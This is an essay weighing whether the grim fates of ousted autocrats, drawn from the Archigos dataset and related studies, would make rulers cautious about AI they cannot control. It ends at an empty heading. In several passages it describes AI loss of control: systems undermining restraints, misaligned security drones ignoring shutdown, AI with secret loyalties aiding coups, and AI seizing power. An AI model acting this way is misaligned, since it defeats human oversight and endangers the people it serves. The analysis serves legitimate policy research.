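# The Fate of Ousted Leaders and Rulers' Caution about AI They Cannot Control

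## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Some national leaders who lose power retire, write memoirs and sit on company boards, while others flee abroad, go to prison or are killed by the people who replaced them. Political scientists call what happens to leaders after they lose office their post-tenure fate. The standard source is Archigos, a dataset that names the effective ruler of each independent state since 1875 and records how each ruler came to power, how they left and what happened to them afterward. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza observed in *Introducing Archigos* that most European and North American heads of state can expect a comfortable retirement even after a foreign policy failure, and that many autocratic rulers in developing societies cannot.

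Researchers in a separate field study whether people will keep control of artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. Governments of every kind now use AI in administration, policing and defence. Together with the work on ousted leaders, this suggests the hypothesis that a ruler who would lose his freedom or his life over a failure may be slower than an elected leader to rely on an AI system he cannot reliably control. If that is right, authoritarian governments have a motive for caution that does not depend on treaties or public opinion.

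The argument has four steps:

1. Autocrats who lose office suffer more than democratic leaders who lose office.
2. An AI system that escapes control could cost a ruler office.
3. Rulers foresee this.
4. They therefore demand more controllability before they deploy such a system.

Controllability means how reliably the people in charge of an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. Only the claim about punishment rests on a large body of data. The claim about AI is a scenario, the claim about foresight concerns what rulers believe, and the conclusion is a prediction about their behavior.

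### How leaders leave, and what counts as an autocracy

Goemans and colleagues classify leaders' exits by whether they followed the country's own rules and conventions. Regular exits do, as when a leader loses an election, reaches a term limit or retires. The rules need not be democratic, so a party chief who hands over to a designated successor also leaves regularly. Irregular exits break the rules, usually through force or the threat of it, such as a coup, popular revolt or assassination. Removal by another state is a separate category that covers only direct intervention, such as an invasion. If a foreign power arranged a coup but local forces carried it out, the exit counts as irregular. Goemans and colleagues therefore code the falls of Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran as irregular.

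Whether leaders are punished after losing office is closely linked to how they left. Within a year, about four in five leaders who left irregularly had gone into exile or prison or died, compared with about 7% of those who left by the rules. To support the argument, though, the figures would have to compare kinds of government rather than kinds of exit.

An autocrat here is the leader of any state that the dataset does not class as a democracy. Goemans and colleagues point out that this makes autocracy a leftover category. Hereditary Saudi Arabia, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire all fall into it and share little except the absence of democracy. Political scientists therefore usually divide autocracies by who holds power and can take it away from the leader. In a party regime, the senior ranks of a ruling party choose the leader and can sometimes replace him. In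 a military regime, the officer corps does so. A monarchy passes power within a family, whose senior members may have a say in the succession. In a personalist regime, one man controls the appointments, the army and any party that exists, so no institution can remove him peacefully. Real governments mix these types, and some drift from one to another under the same ruler.

### What it means to lose control of an AI system

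AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly and describes two routes to it. People may cede control passively by leaving more and more decisions to AI systems, or the systems may actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them. The document also allows for AI gradually accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single moment of escape.

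The definition excludes two related problems. The first is ordinary unreliability, such as when a face-recognition system sends the police to the wrong house, because officials can correct the system or switch it off. The second is control by the wrong person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while covertly advancing the interests of one actor, such as the head of the company that built them. If the drones around a palace answer to the interior minister, the minister could use them to kill the president, but they would still be under someone's control.

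This complicates the argument's last step. A ruler who fears for his own survival will want an AI system that obeys him, but he has much less reason to care whether it is safe for anyone else. The two demands overlap, since he can't stop a system that nobody can stop. But much of what he would ask for is loyalty, and a test for hidden loyalties to his minister could miss quite different dangers.

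### A ruler decides about his security services

Suppose a president has ruled for fifteen years without a serious election. He cannot watch the army himself, so an interior ministry watches it for him, and a guard regiment protects the palace. Both jobs require people, and people can change sides. The guard's commander has several thousand armed men a short drive from the president's bedroom. An adviser proposes handing part of this work to an AI system that would read officers' messages and bank records, rank the officers by likely disloyalty, draft the arrest lists and direct the armed drones around the palace.

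Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace many of them with systems loyal to a single person. This would appeal to rulers, partly because a guard commander cannot bribe a drone. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be careful with fully autonomous systems, but think competition could rush adoption before adequate safeguards exist.

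Several things could go wrong. The rankings may be poor, so that the president jails loyal officers and promotes a plotter. The engineers may have kept a hidden way in. Or training may have given the system a goal that nobody intended and testing missed, and the drones may keep flying after the president orders them down. Davidson and colleagues consider a related case, in which people mount a coup with AI systems without noticing that the systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what their users intend. They suggest that such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seize power themselves.

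The president can accept the system with conditions. He can let it rank officers but not order arrests, keep a human crew with a switch that grounds the drones, and pay a second team of engineers to look for hidden access. In practice, demanding more controllability would mean setting conditions like these. But anyone who can use the switch could also join a coup, and he was considering the system in order to need fewer such people. Human oversight of a military AI system would mainly add expense and delay for an elected leader, but it would also leave the president more vulnerable to a coup.

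### Danger to the ruler, to the regime and to everyone

Talk of what a dictator "has to lose" from AI can run together dangers that give quite different reasons for caution.

The danger to a ruler is the exile, prison or death he can expect on losing office. The danger to a regime is that the party, family or officer corps as a whole loses control of the state. Either can happen without the other. A ruling party may sacrifice its leader over a disaster and keep governing, and a regime may collapse while its last president lives quietly abroad. A warning about danger to the regime should therefore move a ruler only to the extent that he expects to fall with it, and a party's senior members may want more or less caution than he does.

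If an AI failure killed everyone, an elected prime minister would die just as a dictator would. Neither would have a life after office, and nobody would be left to put them on trial. That risk gives every ruler a reason for caution, but it gives autocrats no extra reason, and statistics about ousted leaders are irrelevant to it.

The argument therefore depends on medium-sized failures, or regime-ending failures, which remove a ruler from office but leave the country and its people in existence. Even for these, the data on ousted leaders apply imperfectly, because Archigos records punishments that people inflicted on defeated rulers, usually for revenge or security. If an AI failure only discredits a government, the usual rivals may take over and treat the ousted ruler as such rivals have in the past. If an AI system itself takes command, there is no record of how it would treat the ruler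 it replaced.

### Who has made the argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the personal version explicitly. Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, argues that autocrats have always feared an over-mighty subordinate more than a democratic revolution. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, he points out, but generals, governors and relatives assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI brings into the palace "a subordinate that will be far more powerful than me", and one that he has no chance of controlling. Harari's advice to rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro is not to rush to embrace it. (He also holds, in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that dictatorships are easier for an algorithm to take over than democracies are.)

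Harari argues by analogy with Roman emperors and their generals that uncontrolled AI endangers the ruler in person. But emperors knew the danger generals posed to them and kept appointing generals because they could not hold the frontier without them. The Roman record is therefore rather poor evidence that rulers do without powerful subordinates, though it is good evidence that such subordinates are dangerous. Harari also describes autocrats as paranoid and therefore easy to manipulate, which is a reason to doubt that they will see the danger coming. He advises dictators but does not predict that they will take his advice.

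Elon Musk has made the version of the argument about the regime. The journalist Dylan Butts reported that Musk said in 2023 he had warned senior leaders on a visit to China that a digital superintelligence could usurp the ruling Communist Party. Musk thought the warning had resonated because, in the words TechSpot printed, "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". That reason would apply to an elected government too. This is also Musk's own account of how his remarks were received, and he admitted in the same conversation to vested interests in China, where Tesla has a large factory.

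Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument, that even the most powerful leaders would have good reason to support strong protections against coups that use AI if they did not know who would end up on top. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, and their reasoning applies to presidents and chief executives of all sorts. In these works, neither they nor Harari uses statistics about what happens to ousted leaders. The four-step version here combines separate literatures, which others may well have done before.

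### The evidence that each step needs

Testing the claim that autocrats suffer more after losing power requires data on leaders' fates, sorted by type of government as well as by manner of exit. Goemans and colleagues tabulate fates by manner of exit, so the types of government have to come from a second dataset. The comparison should also separate the effect of autocracy from the effects of poverty, civil war and past coups, all of which may endanger a fallen leader under any type of government. Historical statistics can help more with this step of the argument than with any other.

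As far as anyone knows, no ruler has yet lost power to an AI system, so there is no such record for the claim that escaped AI could remove a ruler from office. Support has to come from tests of present systems, analogies such as Harari's, and detailed scenarios. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, there is evidence that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but it concerns component abilities and does not show that current systems could bring about full loss of control.

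Private briefings and internal documents would be the best evidence of whether rulers foresee the danger, but outsiders seldom see them, and public speeches about AI safety may serve diplomacy or propaganda. Foresight also depends on the misalignment being visible. Davidson and colleagues remark that people are less likely to stage a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. But avoiding obviously disobedient systems is only ordinary prudence. For the argument to add anything, rulers must also hold back from systems that seem to work but whose reliability nobody can confirm.

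The conclusion, that rulers therefore demand more controllability, needs a theory of choice as well as evidence of conduct, because a harsh penalty does not always favour caution. A small calculation shows why. Let V be what staying in office is worth to the ruler and P the penalty that follows ouster. Suppose that an AI system cuts his yearly chance of falling to human rivals by r, adds a chance q of falling through its own failure, and brings other benefits worth B, such as money saved. If the penalty is the same however he falls, deployment pays when

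B > (q − r) × (V + P).

The argument describes the case where q is larger than r, so the system makes ouster more likely and a larger P makes the ruler demand more before deploying it. When r is larger than q, the right-hand side is negative, and a larger P makes him more willing to deploy. Suppose the invented president faces a 10% yearly risk of a coup, and the AI system would cut it to 4% but add 3% through its own failures. His total risk falls from 10% to 7%, and the worse the fate of ousted presidents, the more that reduction matters to him. An elected leader with no coup to fear gets no such reduction, so for him the system only adds the 3% risk. With these numbers, the autocrat would accept a less controllable system than the elected leader would.

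Personal exposure should therefore deter a ruler most from AI that he wants for money or prestige, and least from AI that he wants to protect him. Even this assumes that he compares the probabilities calmly. Goemans and colleagues relate their data partly to gambling for resurrection, the theory that leaders who expect to lose office take risks in the hope of surviving. They add that escalating a conflict could be rational for a leader who expects severe punishment, whereas the argument implies that he would be cautious.

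To support the argument, evidence from rulers' conduct would have to show that those with more to fear for themselves place stricter conditions on the same kind of AI system than those with less to fear. It would also have to rule out more ordinary reasons for delay. A government may be slow to put AI into its security services because it lacks chips, money or engineers, or because its censors object to what the system produces.

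## What happens to leaders after they lose office?

Goemans and colleagues' Archigos dataset identifies one ruler at a time for each state. They usually choose the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state, but they make exceptions when someone else holds power. For example, they count Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 because he kept running the country even though he was not president. The version they described covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and has 3,025 entries, one for each period a leader spent in power. Earlier lists of leaders gave little beyond the dates they took and lost office.

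### How Archigos records a leader's fate

Goemans and colleagues classify what happened to each leader in the first year after losing office as no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death. If a leader suffered more than one of these, they record only the most severe. They count house arrest as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy as exile because they consider an embassy foreign territory.

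These rules can give odd results. If soldiers confine a president to his villa for a week and then put him on a plane to Madrid, he is recorded as imprisoned, because prison ranks above exile, even if he lives freely in Spain for the rest of his life. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) mentions a Bolivian ruler, Ovando Candia, who counts as an exile because he spent a single day in the Argentine embassy after the 1970 coup.

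By rule, Archigos records no fate for leaders who died in office or within six months of leaving it, but in practice this must apply only to natural deaths. Goemans and colleagues list 577 irregular exits and give a fate for 567 of them, so at most ten are missing, yet assassins acting without support killed 24 leaders after 1918. The deaths in their table therefore seem to include both leaders who died while being removed and leaders whom a new government executed. A ruler weighing his own risk may not care about the difference, but it matters for explaining why successors punish, because a lone assassin does not succeed the leader he kills.

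Goemans (2008) explains in *Which Way Out?* that he chose the one-year limit to capture punishment for what leaders did in office. A longer window could also include cases such as a former president who spends three years abroad organizing a rebellion and then goes to prison for it.

The drawback is that Archigos misses whatever happens later. Augusto Pinochet of Chile is recorded as unpunished, although he eventually lost the lifelong immunity that his own constitution gave him. Juan José Torres, whom a coup removed in Bolivia in 1971, is recorded as an exile, although assassins later killed him abroad. Archigos can also make a leader's fate look worse than it turned out to be. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus fled a coup in 1974 and was back as president five months later, and Kubota and colleagues found that 58% of the 91 exiled leaders they tracked eventually went home. Because soldiers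 act within days and courts can take years, the window probably covers most of what follows a coup and much less of what follows a criminal investigation. Former leaders of democracies, whose main danger is the courts, may therefore look somewhat safer in the data than they are.

Coders also disagree about particular cases. Archigos treats the 2014 falls of Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine and Blaise Compaoré in Burkina Faso as regular exits. Kubota and colleagues looked at how the two men lost power and reclassified both exits as irregular, along with two others. They also changed the fate of six leaders, recoding three as exiled and three as not exiled. Their corrections affected perhaps one in eight of the 85 Archigos cases they started from, which is enough to matter for a single country's history but unlikely to overturn large differences between groups.

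According to the University of Rochester's *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*, the latest release, version 4.1, runs to the end of 2015 and comes with almost 900 pages of case descriptions. Readers can use these to check the reasoning behind a coding. The published tables below are older and stop in 2003 or 2004.

### Fate by manner of exit

Goemans and colleagues give figures since 1875, and Goemans gives them for 1919 to 2003. Goemans includes 43 removals by foreign forces among irregular exits, while Goemans and colleagues list such removals separately.

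| How the leader left | Period | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 1875–2004 | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | Goemans and colleagues |
| Irregularly | 1875–2004 | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% | Goemans and colleagues |
| Removed by another state | 1875–2004 | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% | Goemans and colleagues |
| By the rules | 1919–2003 | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | Goemans |
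| Irregularly | 1919–2003 | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% | Goemans |

The results for the two periods are very similar. Over the longer one, three of the 1,893 leaders who left office by the rules were killed within a year, compared with 114 of the 567 who left irregularly. Goemans puts the overall chance of punishment at 8% after a regular exit and 80% after an irregular one.

Coups are the most common kind of irregular exit, so a ruler has more reason to fear his own officers than rebels or protesters. Goemans and colleagues have details for 501 leaders removed by domestic or foreign forces, nearly all of them after 1918. Military actors removed 260 of these, a little over half. Rebels removed 54, and popular protest removed 31, about 6%.

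### Fate by type of government

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) compared what happened to democratic and nondemocratic leaders who lost office between 1919 and 2004. Of 1,059 nondemocratic leaders, 59% escaped punishment, 23% went into exile, 12% went to prison and 7% lost their lives. Of 763 democratic leaders, 93% escaped punishment, 3% went into exile, 3% went to prison and 1% lost their lives.

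About 41% of nondemocratic leaders suffered some punishment after losing office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. The argument about AI rests on this difference. Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, cites a separate count by the political scientist Abel Escribà-Folch, in which 47% of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 met exile, prison or death. That count covers a different period and may define dictators differently, but the figure is in the same range.

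The 41% is an average over ousted leaders and should not be read as the prospect facing a typical autocrat, because each spell in power counts once, however long it lasted. In Archigos as a whole, the median spell is only 729 days, while one in twenty lasts more than 16 years. Unstable countries have more leaders and so contribute more cases. In the extreme case of Haiti, eight presidents fell between December 1908 and July 1915, and together they count eight times as much as a dictator who ruled for thirty years. Four of them went into exile, one went to prison, one died in an explosion and one faced execution. The eighth took refuge in the French legation, but a mob dragged him out and tore him to pieces.

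### How much of the gap comes from the way leaders leave?

Autocrats lose office by force more often than elected leaders do, and most leaders who are punished were removed by force. The gap between 41% and 7% could therefore reflect how autocrats leave office more than the fact that they are autocrats. Published totals allow a rough check of this explanation.

Suppose that punishment follows 8% of regular exits and 80% of irregular ones under every form of government, and that a share *s* of nondemocratic leaders left irregularly. The share punished would then be

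0.80*s* + 0.08(1 − *s*).

This equals 41% when *s* is 0.33 ÷ 0.72, or about 46%. So if nearly half of the autocrats had left irregularly, the manner of exit would account for their whole record.

That share is slightly above the possible maximum. Goemans's table covers 1,802 leaders and the table by Debs and Goemans covers 1,822, and about 27% were punished in both, so the two sets of leaders must be nearly the same. Goemans counts 473 irregular exits. If all of those leaders had been nondemocratic, they would make up 45% of the 1,059 nondemocratic leaders. But coups also removed some elected leaders, including Salvador Allende in 1973.

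The totals also limit how many elected leaders can have left office irregularly. About 53 of the 763 democratic leaders were punished. If punishment followed four in five of their irregular exits, as it did for leaders generally, at most 67 of them left irregularly. Irregular exits would then make up 38% of nondemocratic exits and 9% of democratic ones, and the difference would account for about 21 points of the 34-point gap. If no elected leaders left irregularly, the difference would account for about 32 points.

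On these assumptions, the manner of exit explains between three-fifths and nearly all of the gap. Any remainder would mean that autocrats fared worse than elected leaders who left in the same way. For example, if all the punished democrats had left irregularly, about 15% of the autocrats who left by the rules would have been punished, compared with almost none of the elected leaders who did so. These estimates use rounded totals, and they would be wrong if coup-makers treated elected leaders much more gently than they treated autocrats.

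A table that sorted the same leaders by both regime and manner of exit would replace the guesswork. Neither published table does this, but a researcher could build one by joining version 4.1 of Archigos, which has most of the data, to a classification of regimes. Newer data may not help, because the dataset described in *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) goes back to 1789 and records how leaders left office but lists no variable for what happened to them afterward.

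*Last Step to the Throne*, a paper on the conflict between rulers and their successors, cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that most leadership changes in authoritarian regimes after the Second World War were non-constitutional. This suggests a higher share of forced exits than the 45% ceiling above. The categories don't quite match, however, because a removal can follow a country's conventions, and so count as regular, without following its constitution. Svolik's count also leaves out the years between the wars.

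Even if the manner of exit explained the entire gap, autocracy would still lead to punishment by making forced exit more likely. An autocracy usually has no procedure for removing a ruler against his will, so those who want him gone have to use force. A ruler whose party can retire him on a pension should expect a fate closer to that of an elected leader.

Poverty and past coups could also lead to both autocracy and forced exits. To test for this, Goemans estimated the risk of each kind of removal for 2,130 leaders in 164 countries, adjusting for income, growth, trade, population, civil war and how the leader came to power. For leaders alike in these respects, his estimates imply that a prime minister in a parliamentary democracy faced about half an autocrat's risk of irregular removal. A president in a presidential democracy faced about 30% less risk than an autocrat, but that difference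 could be due to chance. Leaders of mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, faced about 60% more risk than autocrats, though many of them would count as autocrats in the broad sense. Goemans did not run the same test on punishments, so the evidence that regime type affects a leader's fate still comes from simple comparisons.

### Why successors punish

Goemans argues that an irregular exit is dangerous for a ruler because a deposed ruler can come back. People who seize power by force have good reason to make it hard for their predecessor to rally supporters, and they can do this by jailing, exiling or killing him. The punishment is therefore a precaution rather than a judgement on how he governed.

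The precaution is reasonable, because deposed rulers do return. Of the 91 exiles Kubota and colleagues traced, 53 went home, and about ten of those led their countries again. João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau lost a civil war and went to Portugal in 1999. Parliament passed an amnesty in 2005, and within months he had returned, run for president and won. Almost half of the 91 kept some political influence at home while abroad, for instance by negotiating with the new government or encouraging supporters to attempt a coup.

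*The Killing Game* models struggles for the throne as a repeated game in which the winner can execute the loser or spare him. A spared loser competes again in the next round, so executing him gives the winner an extra period of quiet. But the winner may later lose to somebody else, who might be too afraid of a known killer to let him live. A new ruler may therefore spare his rival to improve his own chances of survival if he is ousted. In equilibrium, a ruler's decision depends on what earlier rulers did, so a country can settle into a habit of sparing losers or of killing them. The model also implies that rulers have a much stronger incentive to kill their predecessors where power passes within a dynasty than in other dictatorships.

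This reasoning suggests why elected leaders are safer. A defeated prime minister may also return to power by winning the next election, but his successor would then lose only a job, which he could try to win back. The successor therefore gains little by jailing him, and would have to get past the courts to do it. An autocrat's successor can put his own life at risk by leaving the old ruler unpunished.

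Autocrats sometimes arrange their safety before leaving power. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana had a new constitution written that gave members of his regime immunity from prosecution at home before he held competitive elections. Tanaka compared autocrats who did and did not hold competitive elections between 1960 and 2004, adjusting for measurable differences between them, and found that those who held elections were more likely to leave power peacefully. He attributes this to the legitimacy that elections give and to bargains like Rawlings's. However, rulers who already expected gentle treatment may have been more willing to risk an election, and Tanaka's method can rule this out only to the extent that his data capture that expectation.

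A ruler's fate may also depend on who takes over. Goemans and colleagues list 56 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2004. The outgoing ruler went into exile or prison in 16 of them (29%). That is lower than the 41% for nondemocratic leaders generally, though the groups differ in many ways.

An ousted ruler's fate after an AI disaster is hard to forecast because it depends on his successor's motive. If the disaster so discredited him that nobody would follow him again, a new government would have less reason to fear his return and so less reason to kill him. Public anger, however, could give it more reason to kill him. The historical rates don't separate these motives, so they can't show which would prevail.

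Goemans and colleagues ask why anyone would want to be president of Haiti. They suggest that staying out of power may be no safer, since those in power persecute their rivals, and that the office offers a chance to become rich. If so, the fate of ousted leaders overstates the risk of holding office, because a ruler would have faced some of the same danger in private life. The penalty for losing office would still be as severe, and that penalty is what bears on a decision about AI.

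### The penalty and the chance of paying it

The 41% and 7% cover only leaders who had lost office, and elected leaders lose office far more often. Goemans estimated the chances of removal for a leader who came to power by the rules and kept his country at peace. Such an autocrat was almost certain to avoid regular removal for at least five years, and had about a 14% chance of irregular removal in that time. A prime minister in a parliamentary democracy had only about a 5% chance of irregular removal, but an 88% chance of regular removal. Goemans warns against putting much weight on the figures for regular removal because their margins of error are very wide.

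Combining these figures with the rates of punishment gives a rough estimate of each leader's risk, rough because the figures come from different tables. The autocrat has a 14% chance of irregular removal and an 80% chance of punishment after it, so his chance of being punished this way within five years is about 11%. The prime minister has roughly a 90% chance of losing office, regularly or irregularly, and at the 7% rate for democratic leaders her chance of punishment is about 6%. For the leader of a mixed regime, whose chance of irregular removal over five years was about 23%, the same method gives at least 18%. The autocrat is still worse off than the prime minister, and his punishment is more likely to be severe. But the nearly sixfold difference in the rate of punishment after losing office shrinks to a less than twofold difference in the chance of being punished within five years.

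Archigos records 184 leaders who died of natural causes in power, and the tables of punishment leave out nearly all of them. An ageing ruler with a docile party and no obvious rival may reasonably expect to die in office too, and if he does, the fate of ousted leaders will be a remote concern to him.

The calculation for the invented president multiplies the penalty for ouster by the change in his chance of being ousted. If an unreliable system adds one percentage point to that chance, the risk of punishment rises by about 0.4 points for the average nondemocratic leader and 0.07 for the average democratic one. For an autocrat whose officers would remove him by force, it rises by closer to 0.8. The low chance of ouster in ordinary years instead affects how much staying in office is worth. A prime minister who will probably be gone within five years has few years of power left to lose, while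 an autocrat whom nobody is likely to remove may be risking decades.

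## Which rulers face the harsh penalties?

Among nondemocratic leaders, 41% met exile, prison or death after losing office. They include colonels who had ruled for a few months, party chiefs who had ruled for decades and kings who had expected to rule for life, so the average is a poor guide to the danger most of them faced. That danger depends on who keeps a ruler in power, who replaces him, and whether he has time to bargain before he leaves. In several of the governments most likely to make decisions about powerful AI, ousted leaders have fared quite differently from the average.

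### Officers, civilians and monarchs

Debs and Goemans divided nondemocratic leaders into civilian dictators, military dictators and monarchs, and found that civilian dictators fared best after losing office. Debs later counted the dictators killed by their successors, and Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* (2017) gives his figures for 1946 to 2004. Autocratic successors killed 28 of the 203 military dictators they replaced (14%) and 21 of the 275 other dictators (8%). New democracies killed none of the 51 military dictators and 45 others they replaced. If they had killed at the same rates as autocratic successors, about ten of those 96 would have died.

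Debs (2016), in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?*, attributes the pattern to the threat a deposed soldier still poses. An officer who took power with troops could use troops to take it back, and nobody can hold him to a promise not to. Debs (2010) had already modeled the problem as a game in which the leader decides whether to introduce democracy, the other factions decide whether to remove him and whether to kill him, and the survivors divide the spoils. The better a leader is at violence, the more the others gain by killing him when he falls. Elections weaken this motive, because skill with violence wins few votes and an elected president has less to fear from a retired general. A military dictator therefore gains more than a civilian one by ensuring that a democracy follows him.

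Dictators who hand over to a democracy may also still have had enough support to arrange a safe exit, which would make democracy look safer for ousted dictators than it is. The zero also depends on how one counts the months of transition. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, list Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania among the last dictators before democracy. Soldiers shot him in December 1989, five months before the first free election.

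Debs's reasoning would extend to a civilian who took personal command of armed AI systems. His successor would have as much reason to kill him as to kill a general if he could still direct the systems after his fall, but no such reason if command passed with the office.

Rulers also differ in how likely they are to fall. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, traced how 773 people who took control of autocracies between 1950 and 2016 left power. Their model compared the odds of each kind of exit with the odds of staying in power that year. Monarchs had about one-eighth of a civilian dictator's odds of losing power to a rebellion, a mass protest or a coup that changed the regime. Military dictators had about twice a civilian dictator's odds of being removed by their own colleagues and about twice the odds of resigning voluntarily.

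That double pattern may explain why scholars cite the same article for opposite claims about military rulers. Albertus and Menaldo credit the political scientist Abel Escribà-Folch with showing that punishment falls mainly on personalist and military rulers. Baturo, in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, cites the article as evidence that former rulers of party and military regimes can do well in retirement. Both could be right if juntas change leaders often, sometimes by agreement and sometimes by force. Both readings are consistent with personalist rulers faring worse than party rulers.

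How a ruler took power matters too. Sudduth and Bell estimate that leaders who overthrew a whole regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than leaders who emerged from a reshuffle inside one. A rebel commander who has just beaten the old army has shown challengers what his supporters can do, while an heir has shown them little. This protection fades over time, and it does not cover assassination or plots by the ruler's own associates.

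### Leaving on agreed terms

Some autocrats reduce their risk of punishment by writing the constitution their successors will live under. Albertus and Menaldo studied the last autocrat in power before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They used Archigos to find each ruler's fate and a database of written constitutions to see whether the new democracy kept one made by the dictatorship. Of the 54 rulers whose democratic successors kept such a constitution, five (9%) suffered exile or prison. Of the other 59, 14 (24%) suffered exile, prison or death. (Albertus and Menaldo print 4% and 12% because they divide both numbers by all 113 cases.) They estimate by regression that an inherited constitution reduces the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points, or by 19 points after they allow for the ruler's record in wars and international crises.

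In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's constitution protected his regime by making members of it senators for life, tilting the electoral system toward his allies and letting the armed forces choose their own head. In South Africa, the outgoing National Party secured a share in government for five years and a clause that kept soldiers, police and civil servants in their jobs. Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why new democracies keep such bargains. Opponents struggle to assemble a majority for repeal, the army knows which clauses to defend, and a government that ignores an immunity law weakens respect for its other laws.

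Their list of autocrats follows a strict definition of democracy, so it includes William Gladstone as the last autocrat of the United Kingdom, in 1885, and prime ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden as rulers who left their own constitutions in force and went unpunished. Nobody would have expected those men to go to prison, but leaving out all five changes the comparison only slightly, to 10% against 24%.

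A harder problem is that a ruler with a loyal army and a weak opposition can get both a favourable constitution and a safe retirement, even if the constitution does not cause the safety. Albertus and Menaldo try to address this with instrumental variables, using only the differences in constitutions that they can trace to the strength of the state and of its legislature before the transition. That works only if state strength affects a ruler's fate solely through the constitution. But a strong state may also be better able to punish former leaders, and they control for income elsewhere because richer countries may be better able to do so. The association looks solid, but the evidence that the constitution itself protects the ruler is weaker.

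A ruler who goes unpunished in the year after losing power can still be punished later. Albertus and Menaldo list Gregorio Álvarez of Uruguay, one of Debs's examples of a general who made way for democracy, as unpunished in 1985. Uruguay jailed him in 2007 for crimes committed under the dictatorship, and he died a prisoner in 2016.

Such bargains take months or years to negotiate. A ruler who lost power suddenly after an AI failure would have little time to reach one, so he could take reassurance from the lower figures for negotiated exits only if he had made arrangements in advance.

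### Is exile a punishment?

Exile accounts for more than half of the recorded penalties of nondemocratic leaders, so how much more danger they face than democratic leaders depends on whether exile counts as a harsh penalty. If it does not, the share of leaders punished in Debs and Goemans's figures falls from 41% to about 19% for nondemocratic leaders and from 7% to about 4% for democratic ones. The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 15, but nondemocratic leaders are still almost five times as likely to be punished.

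Kubota and colleagues argue that researchers should stop grouping exile with prison and death. Most of the 91 exiles they traced went home, and more than 70% of those who returned had their government's permission. Of those whose exile had ended, about a third died abroad, and assassins killed only two. Exile could still be long and unpleasant. Those who returned had waited an average of six and a half years, and Goukouni Oueddei of Chad waited 27. About a third of the 91 faced prosecution at home, and about a third had to move to another host country. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011 after France refused him, was sentenced to life in prison in his absence, and died in 2019 without returning.

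Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) conclude in *Life after exile*, the published version of this work, that the majority of exiled leaders return home and resume power. "Power" has to be read broadly here, because the earlier working paper found that 58% of the 53 returners regained some public office, while about ten led their countries again. Even if those ten or so are counted separately from the 58%, the two groups together make up fewer than half of all 91 exiles.

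A ruler usually chooses exile because he expects something worse at home. A comfortable life abroad therefore shows that another government was willing to take him in, but it is little evidence of how much danger he escaped. For a ruler making a decision about AI, the practical question is whether exile would still be possible.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares leaders who presided over mass atrocities, whom it calls culpable, with those who did not. The two groups used to go into exile at almost the same rate, but culpable leaders are now about six times less likely to go. Krcmaric dates the change to 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Pinochet in London. *The Price of Justice*, an earlier version of the work, treats that arrest as a sudden shock to other leaders' expectations. A brutal ruler who can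 no longer go into exile has more reason to fight on.

Kubota and colleagues found no sign among their 91 exiles that brutal leaders had stopped fleeing. If they had, recent exiles should have milder records than earlier ones, but they do not on a five-point scale of state terror. However, the sample contains only leaders who fled, so it cannot show how many brutal leaders stayed. The scale also averages abuses over a leader's whole time in power, which may hide a single massacre. Krcmaric's comparison fits the question better, but mass atrocities are rare, so its sixfold difference probably rests on a small number of leaders.

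Later events have complicated this argument. In his summary of the article *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric named Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who preferred clinging to power to leaving. Assad held on through more than a decade of war, but when his army collapsed in December 2024 he fled to Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum. Sheikh Hasina, who had led Bangladesh since 2009, flew to India in August 2024 after her security forces killed hundreds of protesters but failed to stop the uprising. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence.

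Neither Russia nor India belongs to the International Criminal Court. International prosecution seems to have left ousted rulers with fewer safe countries, but a ruler with a powerful ally can still escape. The presidents of China and Russia are in a worse position, because no larger power backs them as Moscow backed Assad. The Court has also had an arrest warrant out for Vladimir Putin since March 2023.

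### How many autocrats die in power?

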